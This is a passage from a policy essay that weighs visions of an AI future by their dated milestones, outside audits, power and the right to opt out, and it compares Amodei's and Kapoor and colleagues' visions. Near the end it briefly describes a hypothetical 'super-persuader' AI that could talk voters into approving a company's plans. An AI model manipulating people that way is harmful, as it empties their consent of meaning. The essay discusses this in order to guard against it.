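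Promised benefits need dates for a similar reason. If a company promises that AI will eventually cure most cancers, nobody who hears the promise will ever be able to show that it failed. The company could instead promise that a drug it helped to design will enter a large trial by the end of 2029, and say what it would conclude if that didn't happen, such as that it had chosen the wrong disease or overestimated what its models could do.

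Companies that choose their own milestones may pick ones they are sure to reach, so outsiders should help to choose them. A public date can also push people to take risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage its seals, but managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. So a company should set dates for delivering benefits and publishing evidence, but it should launch a dangerous system only after the system passes a test, however long that takes.

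### Checks by outsiders

A developer's own report that it has met its commitments is weak evidence. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord includes outside checks, and in December the companies agreed on dates for them.

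*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadlines are specific, and anyone will be able to see whether the companies have hired their auditors. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

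The companies will also hire their own examiners, an arrangement with a poor record in finance. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could help if it chose the auditors or at least received their full reports.

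METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 is a more encouraging example. METR and another research group had deep access to the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents, and they published the gaps they found, which the company might have preferred to avoid. OpenAI extended its monitoring as a result. It deserves credit for letting the reviewers in, but it could stop inviting them, so a lasting check would give reviewers a right of access.

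Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg, at the signing of the accord, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Audits may build that confidence, but they must also be able to reduce it, because passing an audit that nobody could fail would mean very little.

### Room for a different life

A future can offer people a lot and still leave no place for those who don't want it. In the essays from Imagining the Digital Future, Avi Bar-Zeev expects some people to build their lives around AI, others to adopt it late for practical reasons, and a third group, "the modern Amish", to resist it. He worries that these groups could become something like castes.

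The Amish can refuse much of modern life partly because they can afford farmland. They also needed an exemption from compulsory schooling, which the US Supreme Court gave them in 1972 when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. If an AI-driven economy made land ten times as expensive, or if people could see a doctor only through an AI assistant, a legal right to refuse AI would be of little use.

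A vision should say which services will remain available without AI, and whether people who refuse it will still get their share of the wealth. Those people would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by AI, which is a further reason not to make their share depend on using it. A vision should also admit that the freedom to refuse has limits and that some cases will be hard, such as when parents refuse an AI-designed vaccine for a dying child rather than for themselves.

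### Two visions compared

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known optimistic vision from a leading developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a very different one in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announce STABL, a nonprofit research organisation, and explain its outlook with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

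Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives take only AI's power seriously, and they find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same. Both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks to change, and disagree mainly about whether to welcome it. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and try to protect existing jobs and institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, a position they consider missing from the debate. They think AI will be transformative, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They want serious reform of institutions, and defences against AI risks that don't depend only on making the models behave well.

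The table applies the requirements above to both. Kapoor and colleagues don't build frontier AI, so they can't promise to stop it or share its profits. Their column covers the outlook and the four theses they set out for STABL.

| What a vision should contain | *Machines of Loving Grace* | *The missing quadrant* |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits, and how | Partly met: detailed about cures, much less so about who pays for them | Partly met: asks how benefits get through trials and institutions |
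| Income and work on the way | Barely met: lists possible solutions without choosing one | Partly met: plans to study disruption to jobs, but the theses offer no income plan |
| What people still decide | Barely met: doesn't want AI to replace judges, but draws no general line | Partly met: keeps human institutions at the centre |
| Who holds power, and how to remove them | Partly met: favours democracies over autocracies, but has no way to remove AI companies | Partly met: wants institutions reformed, but the theses name no power of removal |
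| Risks accepted and reasons to stop | Not met: concentrates on benefits | Partly met: favours many defences, but the theses set no stopping point |
| Dated milestones that can fail | Partly met: gives 5 to 10 years for its cures, from an unknown starting date | Partly met: promises regular tests of AI, but the theses set no dates for benefits |
| Checks by outsiders | Not met | Largely met: plans independent tests of what AI can do |
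| Room for a different life | Barely met: rejects coercion, but treats opting out as a problem | Indirectly met: slower change gives people more time to choose |

Amodei has since written a companion essay about risks, which would improve his score in several rows, particularly on the power of AI companies. His lack of a starting date is harder to excuse. The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought might be as early as 2026 but could take much longer. If most infectious diseases are still common in 2036, he can say that the period began later than 2026.

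Kapoor and colleagues use the prediction of a century's progress in a few years as an example of a view that often ignores bottlenecks. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who discusses slow experiments, clinical trials and human obstacles at some length. But they go further than he does by treating the bottlenecks as the main problem to work on. They ask, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests when trials hold up a drug, and how regulators might change their procedures. A health ministry could start on these questions this year, regardless of which company builds the best model.

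Kapoor and colleagues' own vision is most vulnerable on timing. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. AI's recent mathematical proofs are consistent with this gap, because proofs are easy to check. But if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably overtake the best human researchers in 2027, institutions will have very little time to reform. To their credit, Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which could show that they were wrong.

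This improves on some of the earlier work behind their view. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming a separate species. In slides of the same title, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will take decades and says of work that "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." It is hard to imagine what could prove the prediction about work wrong.

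The translator still could not learn from either vision what she would live on if she lost her job next year. Amodei describes a world she might like to reach, and Kapoor and colleagues describe some of the institutions that would have to change first. She would need a government, or a company with money to commit, to say how much support it will provide during the transition and when.

### Believable and still wrong

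A credible vision may still be a bad one. China's government said it would build the Three Gorges Dam. Engineers began work in 1994 and had all the main turbines running by 2012, roughly as planned. The dam produces enormous amounts of electricity, and the government moved more than a million people to make way for it. The plan's credibility didn't settle whether those people should have had to move.

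Besides testing credibility, the requirements that people be able to remove those in charge and live differently if they wish exclude many of the worst futures. They don't exclude them all, since a majority can freely choose something cruel. People might agree on a future that gave every human a good income but relied on billions of digital minds that suffered. Bostrom and colleagues include preventing such mistreatment among their criteria, partly because those minds might be invisible and unable to show distress. None of the surveys of what people hope for would reveal the problem.

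People can also trust someone who doesn't deserve it. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him for decades because he seemed competent and reliable and reported remarkably steady returns, which were invented. His external auditor, a tiny firm in the suburbs of New York, barely checked anything.

Visions of AI are especially open to this mistake because people badly want some of them to be true. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticizes the 2025 essay and suspects that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be right, but admits to wanting that too. The promise of a cure has a similar appeal, particularly to people who are ill.

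Advanced AI could make undeserved trust much easier to win. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A company that had one could give each voter whichever reason would best persuade them to approve its plans, so their agreement would show very little. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of her own. She would still have to trust the adviser's builder, which at present would probably be one of the same few companies.
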